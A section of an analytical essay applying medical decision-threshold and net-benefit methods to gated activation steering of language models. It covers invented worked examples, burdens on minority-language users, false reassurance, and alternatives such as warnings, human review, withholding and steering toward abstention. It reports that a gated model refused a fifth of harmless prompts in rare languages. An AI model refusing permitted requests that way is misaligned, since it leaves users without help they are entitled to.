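The gains are in repairs per 100,000 outputs, with the best choice in bold. Gating is best when the ratio of a break's harm to a repair's benefit is between about 0.005 and 1.5. Below that range, steering every output is best, because the gate misses 100 repairs to avoid 19,012 breaks, and a repair is worth more than 190 breaks. Above it, not steering at all is best. At a 1 per cent base rate, the range shifts to between about 0.003 and 0.76.

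These figures assume a fixed detector threshold. A developer who can change the threshold should choose a new one for each ratio, steering more outputs when breaks matter less. A full decision curve includes this adjustment by using the sensitivity and false-alarm rate recalculated at each treatment threshold.

Liu's experiment with medical exam questions, in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, allows the same comparison with real data. The gate that scaled steering strength by the probe's estimate corrected more answers than constant steering and spoiled fewer, so it is better than constant steering at any ratio of harm to benefit. It corrected 45 answers and spoiled 37, so it is also better than no steering if spoiling an answer does less than 1.2 times as much harm as correcting one does good. But this limit is based on only 82 changed answers and could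 plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.9.

### Objections to net benefit

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* objects that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Defenders of net benefit reply that it requires only the ratio of the two, and that the curve covers a range of ratios. At a 2 per cent base rate, someone who thinks a break is a tenth as important as a repair and someone who thinks they are equally important should both prefer the invented gate. They would disagree only if their ratios fell on different sides of 0.005 or 1.5.

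Patients differ in how much they mind a treatment's side effects, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a personal weight to the formula. Vickers and colleagues suggest labelling the axes of a decision curve "benefit" and "preference" so readers can find the part of the curve that matches their own values. A patient can discuss these values with a doctor, but a language model's developer usually chooses one setting for all users.

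Doctors can also find the theory's thresholds implausible. Djulbegovic and colleagues say this may be because people often depart from expected-utility theory, on which the original model is based. Some other versions of the model include regret. But a surprising threshold can also come from a mistake in the calculation, such as counting an outcome twice. A developer who gets one should check whether $C$ leaves out something important, such as the work a user loses when a spoiled reply contains faulty code.

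Net benefit is harder to explain than AUROC, but AUROC cannot show which of two models leads to better decisions. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that predict prostate cancer. One was better at separating patients with cancer from those without it (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.61), but its predicted probabilities were less accurate. Net benefit reflects both properties because it depends on the number of correct and incorrect decisions at the threshold a doctor would use.

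The formula also treats every break as equally harmful, which is a more serious limitation for steering. If constant steering spoiled a fifth of all good replies, many users would leave, including people the service could have helped. The 19,600th break would then do more harm than the first. The case for steering everything at very low ratios is therefore weaker than it appears in the table. A developer can partly deal with this by giving different kinds of repairs and breaks their own values, but those values are also guesses.

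### Delay and unequal burdens

The formula does not include the time and memory needed to run the detector. A probe adds very little delay. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested gated steering on a model that answers questions about images. The average time per question rose from 84 to 85 milliseconds, and the mechanism used an extra half a gigabyte of memory.

Even a small harm matters if it affects every user. The invented gate gains 312 repairs per 100,000 outputs at a 2 per cent base rate, so it stops being worthwhile if its delay harms each user by more than about 1/320 of the value of a repair. A millisecond's delay almost certainly does less harm than that, but waiting several seconds for a second model might do more.

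Net benefit also adds up gains and losses regardless of which users they affect. Suppose 5 per cent of users in the invented example write in a language in which the detector flags 20 per cent of good replies. If the overall false-alarm rate is still 3 per cent, the rate for everyone else is 2.1 per cent.

| Invented example | Smaller language group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 5,000 | 95,000 |
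| Repaired | 45 | 855 |
| Broken | 196 | 392 |
| Net gain | −151 | +463 |

The gate still gains 312 repairs overall, but it makes the service worse for the smaller group. This could happen in practice, since Aziz and colleagues found that a gated Qwen model refused a fifth of harmless prompts in languages that are rare on the web. Hasanov and colleagues warn that their method may also affect groups differently, but they did not test whether refusals varied across users, languages or kinds of image. A developer can calculate net benefit for each group and use a stricter threshold, or no gate, for any group where it is negative.

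### False reassurance

A negative test result can do harm if it leads people to take fewer precautions. *Cost-effectiveness of Population-Wide Genomic Screening for Hereditary Breast and Ovarian Cancer* (Guzauskas, Garbett and colleagues, 2020) models a programme that tests women for inherited gene variants that raise their risk of cancer. About 0.5 per cent of women carry one, and those who find out can have more frequent scans or preventive surgery. The other women correctly test negative, but they can still get breast cancer, and some might wrongly conclude that they no longer need mammograms.

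The researchers measured the programme's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They then included a small lifetime loss of health for 5 per cent of the women without a variant, to represent the harm from skipped mammograms.

| QALYs gained per 100,000 women | No false reassurance | With false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at age 30 | 288 | 146 |
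| Tested at age 45 | 97 | −44 |

The fall of 142 QALYs at age 30 equals about ten days of healthy life for each woman in that 5 per cent. This loss halves the benefit because women without a variant outnumber carriers by about 200 to one. The researchers assumed the 5 per cent figure, so the model is not evidence of how many women would skip mammograms. They also give the net harm as 90 QALYs elsewhere, which doesn't match the fall of 142, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

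A gate could have a similar effect if users or developers trust replies more because a safety mechanism is in place. Suppose that users in the invented example notice 30 per cent of bad replies when there is no gate, so that 1,400 of the 2,000 go unnoticed. The gate reduces bad replies to 1,688, but if users become less careful and notice only 10 per cent of them, 1,519 go unnoticed. The gate's benefit disappears if users notice less than 17 per cent.

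A gate can also falsely reassure developers. A team might remove another safeguard because the gate rarely fires, or stop reviewing unflagged conversations. Including this harm in net benefit would require testing the whole service with and without the gate, because comparing single replies cannot show how people change their behaviour.

### Other responses to the same alarm

After a flag, the service could decline to answer, add a warning, or ask a person to check the reply instead of steering the model. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* suggests the term "decision threshold" for medicine because doctors also make choices that don't involve treatment, such as referring a patient to a better-equipped clinic. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* gives the general rule of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, given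 the probability of disease.

The following table applies this rule to the flags in the invented example. Gains and losses are fractions of the value of a repair, and a break does as much harm as a repair does good. The figures for asking a person subtract 0.1 for the reviewer's time and the user's wait.

| Invented example: response to a flag | Gain if the reply is bad | Loss if it is good | Threshold | Net gain at 2% base rate | Net gain at 1% base rate |
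|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 29% | +312 | −144 |
| Decline to answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33% | +198 | −351 |
| Add a warning | 0.2 | 0.01 | 5% | +331 | +150 |
| Ask a person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 11% | +1,146 | +423 |

A warning fixes little but does almost no harm, so it remains useful at the lower base rate, where steering does more harm than good. Human review gives the best result, but it requires 4,740 reviews per 100,000 outputs at the 2 per cent base rate, which may be more than the developer can carry out.

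If no reviewers are available, the best action depends on how likely the reply is to be bad. With these invented values, the service should do nothing below 5 per cent, add a warning between 5 and 39 per cent, steer between 39 and 50 per cent, and decline to answer above 50 per cent. This works only if the developer can turn the detector's scores into accurate probabilities.

### When to use a stronger checker

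In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, and a doctor should run another test only when the probability falls between them. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would not rule out the disease well enough to withhold treatment.

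*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold both follow from the treatment threshold and the test's accuracy. When all three thresholds are expressed as odds, the testing threshold is the treatment threshold divided by the positive likelihood ratio, and the test-treatment threshold is the treatment threshold divided by the negative likelihood ratio. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of sick people who test negative divided by the share of healthy people who test negative.

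For a gate, the test could be a larger model that checks flagged cases before steering. In the earlier invented example, the better second check passes 90 per cent of correct flags and 10 per cent of false alarms, so its likelihood ratios are 9 and 0.11. Dividing the treatment odds of 0.4 by these ratios and converting the results to probabilities gives thresholds of 4 and 78 per cent. The gate should ignore cases below 4 per cent, steer those above 78 per cent immediately and check the rest. The weaker check, which passes half of the false alarms, is useful only between 18 and 67 per cent.

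These ranges apply only if checking has no overhead. If each use of the better check has an overhead equal to 5 per cent of the value of a repair, the check is useful only between 15 and 57 per cent. If the overhead is more than about 11 per cent, the gate should never use the check.

### Withholding or regenerating exam answers

Liu's correctness probe was of little use for steering, but it could identify answers to withhold. Withholding the lowest-scoring 30 per cent raised accuracy on the rest by 5.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.5 points from withholding 40 per cent.

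Higher accuracy on the remaining answers does not show whether withholding was worthwhile, because some of the withheld answers were right. Based on the published percentages, withholding 40 per cent of answers removed about 211 wrong answers and 298 right ones, while withholding 30 per cent removed about 178 wrong and 204 right. Withholding 30 per cent is therefore worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth at least 1.15 times as much as providing a right one. This could easily be true in medicine, because a doctor may act on a wrong answer but can look elsewhere if given none.

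Withholding the additional 10 per cent removed about three right answers for every wrong one. Choosing answers at random would have removed only two right answers for every wrong one, although this difference could be due to chance. A developer choosing a threshold should look at these additional cases separately, because an average over all withheld answers can hide poor choices among the additional ones.

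Another option is to generate several answers to each question and take the most common one. Liu did this with ten answers per question and raised accuracy by 7.4 points, far more than any steering vector did. This requires ten times as much computation, but a gate could reduce that by generating extra answers only when the first is doubtful. If it did so for 40 per cent of questions, it would generate an average of 4.6 answers per question instead of 10. Liu did not test this combination, so the gain from it is unknown.

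When asked to criticise and revise its own answers, the model corrected 133 wrong answers but spoiled 208 correct ones. These counts imply a repair rate of about 34 per cent and a break rate of 24 per cent. If the same rates held for flagged answers, a gate for self-criticism would need a PPV above 41 per cent to do more good than harm, assuming that corrections and spoiled answers matter equally.

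### Steering a model to abstain

Steering and abstaining can also be combined. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov and colleagues steered LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, toward choosing "Unanswerable" when an image supported no answer. They used a sparse autoencoder to find three features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and three that were more active when it answered correctly. Their steering vector $v$ strengthens the first three features and weakens the second three.

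The uniform version of the method adds $v$ at full strength to every input. The gated version multiplies it by

$$g(x) = σ\left(\frac{u(x) - τ}{T}\right)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the average activity of the abstention features at the end of the prompt. The researchers averaged $u$ over examples where the model abstained and over examples where it answered, then set $τ$ to the midpoint of the two averages and $T$ to a quarter of their difference. An input at the abstention average therefore receives 88 per cent of the full push, but one at the answer average still receives 12 per cent.

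The researchers considered versions with and without the gate when choosing their settings, and all their final configurations use it. They report no test results with the gate switched off, so their results do not show how much the gate contributes, but they compare the gated method with other ways of making the model abstain. The last column in the table shows how common unanswerable questions must be for each method to do more good than harm, if a correct abstention and a correct answer matter equally.

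| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions recognised | Break-even share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 37.5% | 33.2% | – |
| Dr. No, gated | 31.5% | 50.3% | 26% |
| Similar steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 27% |
| Rejecting answers that the model rates as doubtful | 30.4% | 48.5% | 32% |
| Prompt that encourages abstaining | 6.1% | 93.8% | 34% |
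| Fixed bias toward "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% | 38% |

Hasanov and colleagues rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the two accuracy figures, which is low if either figure is low. By this measure, *Dr. No* is the best method in the table and the prompt is the worst. The ranking by net benefit depends on the base rate. With equal values, *Dr. No* is best when between 26 and 37 per cent of questions are unanswerable. Above that range, the prompt is best because its many correct abstentions outweigh the answers it loses. Below it, it is best to use none of these interventions.

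This calculation may undervalue all the methods. LLaVA answered more than 60 per cent of the answerable questions incorrectly, and the calculation counts no improvement when a method replaces one of these wrong answers with an abstention, although users might prefer the abstention.

Results on a second test depended on why a question was unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues used MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version and counts a pair only if the model handles both correctly. When the question did not fit the image, *Dr. No* succeeded on 57.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 54.9 per cent for the best method that rejected doubtful answers. When the correct answer was missing from the options, *Dr. No* succeeded on 30.2 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent. On average over three kinds of question, rejecting low-probability answers succeeded on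 48.1 per cent of pairs and steering on 44.4 per cent, although the margins of error overlapped.

### Cheap and reversible responses

A response that does little harm when it is wrong can have a low threshold, because $C$ is small. $C$ is even smaller if the response can be reversed. A user can ignore an unnecessary warning, or wait a few seconds while a second model checks a reply. But a user who receives a steered reply usually doesn't know that the gate intervened and cannot ask for the original.

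A developer could make steering more reversible by telling users when the gate has fired and offering the unsteered reply. If this made a break only a fifth as harmful as a repair is beneficial, the threshold for the invented gate would fall from 29 to 7 per cent. At a 1 per cent base rate, the gate would then produce a net gain of about 331 repairs instead of a loss of 144. This could work for a gate that reduces flattery or unnecessary doubt, but not for one that prevents help with crimes, since anyone who wanted the harmful reply would ask for it.

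A low threshold is even easier to justify when a bad output can't be undone. Suppose an AI agent is about to make a payment, and a wrong payment would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary pause to ask the user for confirmation. If asking always prevents the mistake, the agent should pause whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.1 per cent.

At such a low threshold, nearly all the pauses could be unnecessary, and users may start to approve payments without reading them. If they then catch only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent. A developer should therefore measure how well a response works after users have seen it many times, because an estimate from the first few alarms may be too favourable.
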